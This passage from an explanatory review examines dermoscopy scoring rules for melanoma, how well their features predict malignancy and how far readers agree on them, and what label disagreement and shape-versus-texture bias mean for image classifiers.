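| 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The Menzies method is stricter about texture. It has no suspicious category, and it classifies any lesion with a symmetrical pattern as benign, whatever structures the lesion contains. This symmetry rule doesn't affect lesions with pseudopods or radial streaming, because neither can occur symmetrically as *Menzies' Method for the Diagnosis of Melanoma* defines them. A broadened network can be symmetrical, though, and the method would classify the coarse-network mole as benign however thick its lines were. It also classifies an asymmetrical lesion as benign if the lesion has no positive feature.

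The original 7-point checklist is the exception. A single major criterion scores one point below its cut-off for melanoma, but an atypical network and grey dots were together enough to classify the fully symmetrical version of the invented lesion as melanoma, at least under the 1998 definitions.

A checklist verdict of "melanoma" may not amount to a diagnosis. De Rosa and colleagues, who include the checklist's originator, describe a lesion with 4 points as "suspicious" and give the pathologist's diagnosis separately.

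### The 2011 revision of the checklist

In 2011 Argenziano and colleagues lowered the 7-point checklist's threshold for removing a lesion from 3 points to 1. Lallas, Apalla and Chaidemenos explain why in *New Trends in Dermoscopy to Minimize the Risk of Missing Melanoma* (2012). Researchers had built the older rules from clear-cut melanomas and naevi that already looked worrying to the naked eye. Dermatologists had since begun to use dermoscopy for screening, often on patients with many ordinary-looking moles. An early melanoma in these patients may not yet have developed the structures that the rules score. In one ten-year study of high-risk patients, 38% of melanomas scored below 3.

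Eight experienced dermatologists applied both thresholds to images of 100 melanomas, 100 naevi that surgeons had removed and 100 naevi that doctors had only monitored. The published figures are the shares of lesions that would be sent for removal under each threshold. The other figures in this table were calculated from them by subtraction.

| Checklist score | Melanomas | Removed naevi | Monitored naevi |
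|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 28.0% | 74.5% |
| 1 or 2 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 or more | 77.9% | 60.3% | 14.4% |

Under the revision, doctors also remove the lesions in the middle row. They catch about 10 more melanomas in every 100, but also remove 11 or 12 more naevi in every 100. Naevi are far more common than melanomas. Doctors would remove about 55 extra naevi for each extra melanoma in a clinic where one mole in 50 is a melanoma and the naevi resemble the monitored ones.

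With the lower threshold, a single abnormal structure is enough for removal. The coarse-network mole, if its meshes were irregular as well as thick, would score 2 and be removed. Of all the versions of the rules, this one comes closest to the idea that texture justifies suspicion, because its threshold is for excision rather than diagnosis. Lallas and colleagues add that its designers recommended combining it with clinical information and follow-up.

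### Melanomas with a symmetrical pattern

A symmetrical pattern does not exclude melanoma, so doctors cannot ignore the structures inside a symmetrical lesion. In *Likelihood of finding melanoma when removing a Spitzoid-looking lesion*, Lallas, Moscarella and colleagues (2015) collected 384 lesions with the completely symmetrical look of a Spitz naevus. Most had a starburst of streaks around a dark centre, while others had evenly spread globules or tiny dotted blood vessels. Pathologists diagnosed melanoma in 51 of the 384 lesions (13.3%).

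The two Italian units in the study routinely removed every lesion of this kind from patients aged 12 or older, so the figure is not limited to lesions that worried doctors. It excludes lesions that pathologists classed as atypical Spitz tumours, and it does not apply to other kinds of symmetrical mole, which are far more common.

The Menzies method would class all 51 melanomas as benign, and the ABCD rule would probably do the same for most. For example, a symmetrical Spitz naevus shown by Nachbar and colleagues has abrupt edges in all eight segments, two colours and three structures, yet scores only 3.3 on the ABCD rule. The original 7-point checklist gives no points for regular streaks or globules. Here texture, meaning a recognisable arrangement of structures, justifies removing a lesion that the rules would mostly not flag.

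A starburst does not help identify which of these lesions are malignant. It appeared in 71% of the melanomas and 61% of the naevi, a difference that could easily be chance. Age was far more informative. Only one of the 51 melanomas was in a patient aged 20 or younger, whereas after 50 a lesion was at least as likely to be a melanoma as a naevus. Melanomas also made up 32% of the nodular lesions, compared with 12% of the flat or slightly raised ones. The same units usually monitor typical Spitz-like lesions in children under 12 instead of removing them, because melanoma before puberty is extremely rare. Identical starbursts therefore call for different decisions in a child of ten and a woman of 60.

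A symmetrical pattern makes melanoma less likely but does not rule it out. In the study by Carrera and colleagues, readers marked the pattern as symmetrical across two axes in 12.3% of their readings of melanomas and 35.7% of their readings of naevi. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.34, which means that symmetry cut the odds of melanoma by about two-thirds. The Menzies method rules out melanoma when the pattern is symmetrical, which amounts to a ratio of zero. Menzies requires symmetry across every axis, which is harder to satisfy, so the ratio for his criterion may be lower than 0.34. *Dermoscopy of External Ear Melanocytic Lesions* reports asymmetry of pattern in 49 of 56 malignant lesions on the outer ear, so seven lacked it.

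### Why suspicion and malignancy are different judgments

A doctor who calls a mole suspicious is deciding what to do next, and that decision depends on the probability of melanoma, p, and on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that leaving a melanoma in place is R times as bad as cutting out a naevus. Removal is the better choice when R × p is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as p being greater than 1/(R + 1). If R is 50, the doctor should remove any mole with more than about a 2% chance of being a melanoma. If R is 10, the threshold rises to 9%.

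Few doctors work with an explicit R, but their policies imply one. Lallas and colleagues considered it acceptable to remove 6.5 naevi for each melanoma among Spitz-like lesions. Anyone who agrees must think that missing a melanoma is at least 6.5 times as bad as an unnecessary removal. Follow-up makes waiting less risky, so it suits flat, mildly atypical moles. De Rosa and colleagues advise against it for nodular lesions because even a short delay in treating a nodular melanoma may worsen the patient's prognosis.

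Doctors establish malignancy by examining the tissue under a microscope. No change in R can make a naevus malignant, and a high p is a prediction of what the pathologist will find. The pathologist also provides information that can be judged only roughly from the surface, above all the tumour's thickness, on which prognosis largely depends. Mihulecea, Iancu and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection*, tried to estimate thickness from dermoscopic images. One melanoma, which scored 8 points on the 7-point checklist, had blue areas that suggested a depth of more than 4 mm and structures that suggested 2 mm at most, but it measured 0.5 mm under the microscope.

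Pathologists can disagree, so the tissue diagnosis is an imperfect reference standard. But a dermoscopy score can't correct that diagnosis, because researchers fitted the scoring rules to pathologists' diagnoses.

### How far an ABCD score changes the probability

Argenziano and colleagues (1998) recorded how many lesions fell into each band of the ABCD score. A score above 5.45 has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 (84/117 divided by 48/225).

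| TDS | Melanomas (of 117) | Naevi (of 225) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of melanoma in this collection | Probability if one mole in 50 is a melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.75: benign | 18 | 148 | 0.23 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 4.75 to 5.45: suspicious | 15 | 29 | 1.0 | 34% | 2% |
| Above 5.45: melanoma | 84 | 48 | 3.4 | 64% | 6% |

The suspicious band contained 13% of the melanomas and 13% of the naevi, a likelihood ratio of 1, so a score in that band did not change the probability that a mole was a melanoma. With only 44 lesions in the band, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.8. The middle scores on the revised checklist gave a similar result, with 9.9% of melanomas and 11.1% of monitored naevi scoring 1 or 2, a ratio of 0.9.

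It can still be right to remove moles in the suspicious band, from 4.75 to 5.45. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that a score in this band doesn't change the odds of melanoma, so a mole that was worrying enough to remove before scoring still is. A score below 4.75, by contrast, cuts the odds to about a quarter. In Nachbar's trial, all five melanomas that scored below 5.45 were in the suspicious band, so removing every mole that scored 4.75 or more caught them. In Argenziano's collection, the same policy would have caught 15 of the 33 melanomas that scored below 5.45 and missed the other 18.

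A score above 5.45, the band labelled "melanoma", is ample reason to remove a mole but not enough to diagnose melanoma. In Argenziano's collection, where a third of the lesions were melanomas, more than a third of those above 5.45 were naevi. In the clinic with one melanoma in 50 moles, 94% of those above 5.45 would be naevi. That figure may be too high, because Argenziano's naevi were all atypical. But even the likelihood ratio of 9.6 from Nachbar's trial would raise the probability of melanoma only from 2% to 16%.

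These counts also change the comparison between the two trials. The ABCD rule's 85% sensitivity and 66% specificity in the 1998 study come from counting suspicious lesions as positive, whereas Nachbar and colleagues counted only lesions scoring above 5.45. By Nachbar's definition, the rule had 72% sensitivity and 79% specificity in the 1998 study. Between the trials, specificity therefore fell less than the 66% implies, from 90% to 79%, and sensitivity fell more than the 85% implies, from 93% to 72%.

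### Benign lesions that look malignant, and melanomas that look harmless

The bands overlap because naevi and melanomas share structures. Mihulecea and colleagues scored 190 naevi on the 7-point checklist, and 21 reached 3 points or more. Twelve of those 21 also had at least one of three signs of melanoma that the checklist leaves out, most often angular lines. Some suspicious lesions in the study may never have reached a pathologist, so a few of the 21 could have been early melanomas, but most were probably atypical naevi. In Nachbar's trial, the average dysplastic naevus scored 4.69 on the ABCD rule, just below the suspicious band, and some scored as high as 6.8.

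Some lesions with high scores are not made of melanocytes. *Computer-aided dermoscopy for diagnosis of melanoma* gives dermoscopy scores for 122 lesions from Iranian patients. The six melanomas scored between 7.34 and 8.47. Two seborrhoeic keratoses scored 7.91 and 8.09, and a dermatofibroma, a harmless fibrous lump, scored 7.96. Doctors are supposed to exclude such lesions before they apply a melanoma rule, but they can also mistake a melanoma for one of them. *Seborrheic Keratosis‐Like Melanoma* describes 60 melanomas, all from one hospital in Bologna, that doctors had sent to the pathologist as suspected seborrhoeic keratoses.

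Other melanomas show few of the features that any rule counts. Lallas and colleagues, in their 2012 review, cite a study of 63 melanomas that doctors found only because the lesions changed between photographs. Of these, 56 showed no evidence of melanoma by the standard dermoscopic criteria. Small melanomas are also harder to detect. *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms* reports that the revised checklist, despite its low threshold, detected 98% of melanomas more than 5 mm across but only 60% of smaller ones. A further set of rules for avoiding missed melanomas raised detection of the smaller ones to 88%. The paper also cites results for thin melanomas on the legs, of which the ABCD rule detected 43%, the Menzies method 57% and the 7-point checklist 62%.

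Melanomas with little or no pigment lack most of the familiar structures, which are made of pigment. They make up less than 2% of melanomas, according to *Recent advances in dermoscopy*, which lists a milky red colour and irregular blood vessels as the most useful signs. Nodular melanomas can be symmetrical and have few structures. Weber and colleagues cite a study in which 5.8% of them had no asymmetry of structure or colour. The one nodular melanoma that Mihulecea and colleagues examined was symmetrical in shape and scored 2 points on the checklist, but was already 1.2 mm thick. *Dermoscopic evaluation of superficial spreading melanoma* found no specific pattern in 10.3% of superficial spreading melanomas, which grow outwards before they grow down. The lack of a specific pattern was more common in those still confined to the epidermis.

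Dermatologists deal with such cases partly by letting one finding override the score. De Rosa and colleagues advise removing any lesion with signs of regression over more than half its area, even if it has no other sign of melanoma. One such lesion they show scored a single point but was a melanoma in situ. They also advise removing pink lesions with atypical vessels, Spitz-like lesions in adults, and any lesion whose appearance to the naked eye does not fit what the dermatoscope shows. A lesion's history can matter just as much. Menzies's method missed some melanomas, and he concluded from them that dermoscopy cannot be the only basis for deciding whether to remove a lesion.

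### What a classifier would have to report

A classifier that reports only "melanoma" or "benign" combines a probability, a decision and a diagnosis in one label. To separate them, it should first report a calibrated probability, meaning that about six in every 100 moles given a 6% probability of melanoma prove to be melanomas.

Calibration holds only for a particular mix of patients, so the output also has to include the share of melanomas it assumes. A classifier trained on Argenziano's collection that used only the ABCD score would report a 64% chance of melanoma for a mole scoring above 5.45, which is correct for that collection. In the clinic with one melanoma in 50 moles, the correct figure for the same mole is 6%. A doctor who saw only "64%" or "melanoma" could not make that correction without knowing the share of melanomas in the original collection.

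The output should show the recommendation to leave, monitor or remove the mole separately from the probability, along with the threshold used. Two hospitals could then apply different thresholds to the same classifier without changing the probability it reports. The developers should also report how they established the diagnoses in the training data. Pathologists confirm melanomas, but the label "benign" may mean only that a mole did not change during follow-up, and Lallas and colleagues note that some melanomas grow too slowly for short-term monitoring to reveal them. If the classifier used only the photograph, the output should include a warning that it does not account for the patient's age or any change in the mole, since either could change the probability more than most dermoscopic structures do.

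For the mole that scored above 5.45 on the ABCD rule, an adequate report would give a 6% probability of melanoma, assuming that one mole in 50 is a melanoma. It would recommend removal because 6% is above the clinic's 2% threshold, and would leave the diagnosis blank until the pathologist had examined the tissue.

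## How well the cues predict melanoma and how far readers agree on them

Dermatologists' cues are worth teaching to a classifier only if they predict melanoma and dermatologists broadly agree on which lesions have them. The original trials mainly tested whole rules, but Carrera and colleagues tested the individual features in their 2016 study for the International Dermoscopy Society.

### Features marked without a diagnosis

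Twelve clinics in seven countries contributed 477 lesions. The 119 melanomas all had an unequivocal diagnosis from a pathologist. Each of the 358 naevi either had a pathologist's diagnosis or had stayed unchanged during follow-up. Doctors and medical students volunteered as readers through the society's website. Of the 240 who registered, 130 assessed at least 20 lesions, and the analysis uses only those 130 readers' answers. They included 73 dermatologists, 25 dermatology residents and 24 general practitioners, and nearly all used dermoscopy regularly. A median of 12 readers assessed each lesion.

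Carrera and colleagues had readers mark the features they saw without applying a rule or giving a diagnosis, to avoid the bias that arises when a doctor decides a lesion is a melanoma and then finds features to match.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They called values below 0.2 poor, 0.2 to 0.4 fair and 0.4 to 0.6 moderate. In the table, "architectural disorder" means how disorganised the lesion looks to a reader overall. The percentages are shares of readings, not of lesions, and the second column of odds ratios is calculated from the published counts.

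| Feature | Melanoma readings | Naevus readings | Published odds ratio | Odds ratio against all other readings | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked architectural disorder | 39.2% | 12.5% | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| Pattern asymmetry, both axes | 65.3% | 38.7% | 4.9 | 3.0 | 0.37 |
| Contour asymmetry, both axes | 51.2% | 28.9% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| Atypical network | 49.1% | 38.4% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
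| Blue-white veil | 34.9% | 18.7% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Regression | 17.9% | 9.6% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The published odds ratios have different baselines. The ratio for atypical network compares lesions that have one with lesions that have a typical network. It leaves out lesions with no network, which were also melanomas more often than lesions with a typical network. This ratio is useful to a doctor who has already found a network and wants to know how much its appearance matters. A classifier given only a yes or no for "atypical network" would have the much weaker evidence in the next column, where the feature ranks last instead of fourth.

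Asymmetry has a higher odds ratio for melanoma than a blue-white veil because its absence is more informative. A pattern that is asymmetric across both axes multiplies the odds of melanoma by 1.7, slightly less than a veil does (1.9). But full symmetry cuts the odds by about two-thirds, while the absence of a veil cuts them by a fifth.

Some other results fit poorly with the points the rules award. The ABCD rule gives the highest border score to a lesion with abrupt edges in all eight segments, but the odds ratio for melanoma peaked at 3.3 for six segments and fell to 1.9 for eight. Light brown adds 0.5 to the TDS like any other colour, yet readers saw it more often in naevi (90.5% of readings) than in melanomas (84.8%). Irregular brown globules, which earn a point on the 7-point checklist, were almost as common in naevi as in melanomas. The number of colours fit the scoring better, as each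 extra colour multiplied the odds of melanoma by 1.4.

### Why the rules did so much worse than in their first trials

Carrera and colleagues also worked out how the rules would have classified each lesion. The likelihood ratios here are calculated from their figures.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the ROC curve | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD rule (above 4.75) | 74.8% | 59.4% | 0.66 | 1.8 |
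| 7-point checklist (3 or more) | 70.6% | 57.5% | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| Menzies method | 95.1% | 24.8% | 0.60 | 1.3 |

The highest area under the ROC curve was 0.66, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In their first trials, all three rules had sensitivities above 90% and specificities between 71% and 90%.

The lesions were harder to diagnose than those in earlier studies. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that the collection contained few ordinary naevi and many difficult ones, which would lower the specificity of any method. The readers also varied in skill, could skip the tutorials, and viewed the images on whatever screens they had.

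The scoring method also matters, because the researchers calculated the scores from pooled votes instead of having readers apply the rules. They counted a feature as present if at least half of a lesion's readers had marked it, and then added up the points. If each of 12 readers spots a real area of regression 40% of the time, at least six of them will mark it in only about a third of the lesions that have it, and the checklist will miss those points in the rest. Majority voting could therefore explain some of the missed melanomas. It is a less likely cause of the checklist's false alarms, since it also discards features that only one or two readers marked by mistake. It may also have hurt the Menzies method, in which symmetry rules out melanoma. Readers could choose symmetry across two axes, one or none, so a split vote could leave a symmetrical naevus without the finding that should have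 classified it as benign.

The study has no diagnoses by the same readers for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the poor performance came from the rules and how much from the images.

### What experts did with the same features

An earlier study avoided two of these problems by having experts apply the rules themselves. *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, by Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, describes a consensus meeting at which 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed 108 lesions over the internet, with results published in 2003. All the lesions had looked doubtful to the naked eye, and surgeons had removed them. The three rules had specificities of 70% to 71.5% and positive likelihood ratios of 2.8 to 3.0, which are better than the 2016 results but well below the best of the original ones. Pattern analysis had about the same sensitivity as the rules (83.7%) but a higher specificity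 (83.4%) and positive likelihood ratio (5.1).

The meeting's odds ratios compare each feature with all other readings, so the comparable 2016 figures are the calculated ones. Agreement in 2003 is given as kappa. Like the ICC, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two readers each mark a feature in half of all lesions, they will agree half the time by chance, so agreeing 75% of the time gives a kappa of 0.5.

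| Feature | Odds ratio, 2003 | Odds ratio, 2016 | Kappa, 2003 | ICC, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry across both axes | 13.7 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Atypical network | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Regression | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Blue-white veil | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

For atypical network and regression, the odds ratio and the agreement between readers both fell between 2003 and 2016. This would be expected if less expert readers often marked these features in the wrong lesions, because random errors make a feature look similarly common in melanomas and naevi. Readers agreed on asymmetry almost as well in 2016 as in 2003, but its odds ratio fell by more than three-quarters. One possible explanation is that the lesions were harder in 2016. Another is that the experts in 2003 were also diagnosing the lesions, and may have been more likely to see asymmetry in those they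 already thought malignant.

The experts were more consistent with themselves than with each other. When they reassessed 20 of the lesions, the typical kappa was 0.82 for asymmetry, 0.63 for atypical network and 0.66 for regression. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from each expert's stable personal standard for what counts as "atypical" rather than from carelessness.

### Pooled results and very small melanomas

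*Diagnosing malignant melanoma in ambulatory care* (Harrington, Clyne and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies of prediction rules for melanoma. Eight studies of the ABCD rule, at the 4.75 cut-off, gave a pooled sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 72%. Eleven studies of the 7-point checklist gave a pooled sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 80%. The review's abstract puts the checklist's cut-off at 1 point, but the text and tables put it at 3. Six studies of the Menzies method, whose results were not pooled, had an average sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 69%.

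Harrington and colleagues conclude that the ABCD rule is the better of the two pooled rules for ruling out melanoma, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 73% to 93% for the ABCD rule and 61% to 88% for the checklist, and the individual studies varied far more than chance would explain. Only five of the 51 studies took place in primary care. The pooled figures do show that the 2016 results are at the pessimistic end. Across many studies, a positive result on any of the three rules multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 3 or 4.

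Averages like these don't show how much the rules' detection rates depend on a melanoma's size. *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms* compares 50 melanomas up to 5 mm across with 59 larger ones, all of them in situ or less than 0.8 mm thick. The detection rates already mentioned, 60% for the small melanomas and 98% for the larger ones, are for a checklist score of 3 or more, so the revised cut-off of 1 would probably catch more. Asymmetry, one of the best predictors in both 2003 and 2016, was present in only 56% of the small melanomas, compared with at least 90% of the larger ones. Regression was nearly absent in the small melanomas, and 40% of them had no melanoma-specific pattern.

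Size may not be the only reason, because the small melanomas were also at an earlier stage. Of these, 12% had invaded the dermis, compared with 49% of the larger ones. The study included no naevi, so it does not show how many benign moles of the same size a more sensitive rule would flag.

### Do experts use the rules?

Many experts say they prefer pattern analysis to the dermoscopy rules. At the 2003 meeting, 21 of the 40 participants preferred it, 9 the ABCD rule, 4 the Menzies method and 3 the 7-point checklist. Half of the 130 readers in 2016 also preferred pattern analysis. Carrera and colleagues suggest that a doctor may reach a diagnosis from the overall impression and then look for criteria to support it. Expertise in diagnosing skin lesions depends more on recognising patterns than on explicit rules, according to the review of earlier research in *Categorization-driven perceptual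 learning changes perceived similarity*, a 2026 experiment in which people with no medical training learned to sort skin lesions into ten categories.

The agreement figures from 2003 seem to support this, since experts agreed better on the verdict (kappa 0.47 to 0.55, depending on the method) than on most of the features meant to justify it. But a verdict that combines several features can be more reliable than any one of them even when the reader follows the rule exactly, because errors in different features partly cancel out.

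The higher specificity of pattern analysis is also hard to interpret. Experts may recognise the lesion as a whole, or they may use more features than the rules include. Pham and colleagues describe a study in which 175 readers assessed 677 moles on palms and soles. A checklist designed for those sites did no better than the readers' unaided pattern recognition.

*Influence of time on dermoscopic diagnosis and management* tests the first impression more directly. Experts and non-experts diagnosed each image under a time limit, then with unlimited time, then with additional photographs showing the clinical context. Both groups rarely changed their diagnoses of benign lesions. Both diagnosed malignant lesions more accurately with more time and context, and non-experts were more likely to switch to the right diagnosis when given more time. Deliberate analysis thus seems to add to the first impression,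 mainly for malignant lesions, although the study was small and everyone saw the images in the same order.

Even if doctors can manage without rules, the rules may still help them, but the evidence for this is thin. In a 2018 Cochrane review, *Dermoscopy with and without visual inspection*, using a named algorithm made no significant difference to accuracy. The estimates slightly favoured algorithms, but their confidence intervals were wide enough to include either a large benefit or considerable harm.

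When experts mark a feature to justify a diagnosis, the mark partly reflects that diagnosis. A classifier trained on such marks to predict "atypical network" could learn to detect whatever makes experts think of melanoma and report it as that texture.

### Where the disagreement lies

For *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (2024), Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues asked 25 leading dermoscopists for textbook examples of 31 features. Twenty experts then marked the 248 images, with five experts assigned to each image. Agreement was good or excellent for only 14 of the 31 features, even though the images were chosen to show them clearly.

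These results depend heavily on the choice of statistic. For peppering, a sign of regression, pairs of readers agreed 92% of the time, yet kappa was −0.04, which is worse than chance, because nearly every reader marked it. If readers mark a feature 96% of the time, the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, slightly above the observed 92%. With Gwet's AC, an alternative that Liopyris and colleagues preferred, chance agreement is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 7.7%, and the score is 0.91. The higher figure is fairer here, but it shows only that experts recognise a textbook example. We can infer little from it about how often they would mark peppering in a lesion without it.

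The network results best show the difference between seeing a texture and judging it. Experts agreed perfectly that a network of some kind was present, but agreement fell to 70% on whether it was atypical and to 38% on whether it was broadened. When the experts outlined the features, some labelled a region as atypical network while others labelled much the same region as typical. All five readers of an image agreed on the location of a typical network in 36% of the marked area, but on the location of an atypical one in only 3%. Readers of the coarse-network mole would probably all see the lines but disagree on whether they were abnormal.

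Contour has a similar difficulty, because readers have to agree on a lesion's edge before they can judge its symmetry. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) compares 15 annotators' outlines of 2,394 lesions. It measures overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. About a third of the lesions scored above 0.90, but for 23 the outlines did not overlap at all.

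Some disagreement comes from differences between dermatoscopes. In a 2026 study, *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, 20 raters judged how clearly they could see structures in 61 lesions through different dermatoscopes. The estimated chance of a high visibility rating was 60.5% with the best device and 13.9% with the worst. A label made from one photograph may therefore be wrong for a photograph of the same mole taken with a different dermatoscope, because the structure may not be visible in both.

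Agreement can be much higher within a small team. Spadafora, Baschieri and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopic‐Pathologic Correlates of Invasiveness and Nevus Visibility in Nevus‐Associated Melanoma*, report kappas of 0.78 to 1.00 between two dermatologists on the same research team who assessed 340 melanomas that had grown alongside a naevus. Both knew that every lesion was a melanoma of this type. Two colleagues can evidently learn to apply the same standard, but a dermatologist elsewhere might consistently apply a different one.

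### What disputed labels do to a classifier

Random disagreement is the easier kind to deal with, because averaging several readers reduces it. If one reader's marks have an ICC of r and readers err independently, the average of k readers has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With the 2016 figures, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 5 readers for architectural disorder, 7 for asymmetry, 15 for atypical network and 32 for regression. Regression would also need only about 5 readers if they were experts like those of 2003, whose kappa for it was 0.46. With enough readers, expertise may not be essential. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, the pooled labels of untrained people matched the pooled labels of experts well.

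Noisy labels also make a good model look worse than it is. A model that perfectly reproduced the average opinion would correlate with a single reader's marks at only the square root of the ICC (0.46 for atypical network and 0.33 for regression). A low score against one reader's labels may therefore be due more to the reader than to the model.

Averaging across readers does not help when they define a cue differently. If half of the experts include uneven distribution in "atypical network" and half do not, the average matches neither definition, however many readers take part. A model trained on that average can learn how divided experts will be over a lesion, but not which of them is right.

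Concept models, which predict named features first and derive the diagnosis from them, are especially vulnerable to such errors. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained them to identify 200 bird species from 112 features, such as the colour of the back, after reversing some of the feature labels at random. Accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 50.4% with a fifth of them reversed, and to 4.0% with two-fifths reversed. About a quarter of the features accounted for most of the loss, and for nearly every species these included the five that mattered most. An expert could not fully repair the damage by correcting the model's predicted features. When Park and colleagues corrected every one by hand, accuracy rose to 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels, but only to 53.1% for the one trained with two-fifths of the labels reversed.

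Those numbers do not carry over directly to moles. Telling 200 species apart requires many correct features at once, while telling melanomas from naevi is a choice between two classes. Noise also did much less harm in a second data set of animals. But dermatologists' errors cluster in borderline lesions, where a classifier most needs guidance. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that the images neural networks misclassified were also difficult for dermatologists, which suggests that some photographs do not contain enough information for a diagnosis.

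Training AI on the diagnosis alone avoids disputes over features, but pathologists also disagree about diagnoses. In a 2025 study, *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. At least five agreed on 91% of the lesions, but all eight agreed on only 54%. They were unanimous on 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas.

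## How much image classifiers depend on shape, texture and colour

Researchers test which cues a network has learned by altering images and measuring how its answers change. They developed these tests on everyday photographs, during a debate about shape and texture, and later tried them on images of moles.

### The 2018 claim about texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* made the debate prominent. It tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that named either the shape's category or the texture's, 96% of people's followed shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

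This preference for texture came at least partly from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network on nearly every kind of image distortion they tried, except blur. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, against 76% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image, followed by more training on ordinary ones, raised accuracy on ordinary photographs to 77%.

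The results raised hopes that favouring shape would make networks more robust, meaning they would stay accurate on images unlike their training data. The idea was appealing for skin images because a new camera changes colours and fine detail more than it changes a mole's outline.

### Problems with setting cues against each other

The conflict score is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a network uses either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network can therefore appear to have improved at shape when it has only become worse at texture.

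The conflict images are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all ImageNet categories, instead of only the few under test, the networks named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. People had trouble too, especially with the textures. Their agreement on what the textures showed had a kappa of only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

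A network can prefer shape over texture without being sensitive to how parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both images, and guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. Networks trained on repainted photographs had a much stronger preference for shape than standard ones, but did little or no better on these pairs. The clinical rules for moles depend more on arrangement than on outline, so the conflict score could be quite misleading for them.

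Evidence for the texture claim also comes from unaltered photographs. In *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024), accuracy on photographs of the same object differed by up to 66% depending on whether they had the texture the network most associates with that object. But the method is partly circular. Hoak and colleagues identified a photograph's texture by comparing the network's output for it with the outputs for pictures of pure texture. A misclassified photograph is therefore likely to be assigned a texture belonging to the wrong object, which produces some of the gap by itself. People chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

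### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in otherwise normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. None of their methods isolates a cue perfectly.

| Cue | Main method | What it fails to isolate |
|---|---|---|
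| Global shape | Cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the tiles | Shuffling also moves parts and adds false edges between tiles |
| Local shape | The same with a 6 × 6 grid | Smaller tiles break up parts of objects and add more false edges |
| Texture | Apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour | Strong lines survive, and so does about half of the fine detail |
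| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Differences between light and dark remain |

They used photographs from 16 everyday categories and also tested 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The figures show how much accuracy remained after each change.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
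| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With standard training, ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The same design lost far less accuracy after modern training, which is longer and uses more heavily altered images, so training can matter as much as design. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, was the model closest to people.

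The contrast between 80% and 28% is not clear-cut, because the two changes were not equally strong. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, the filter left 52% of the texture, while a 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The test shows that ResNet-50 can do without much of the fine detail, but not what would happen if texture were disrupted as thoroughly as shape.

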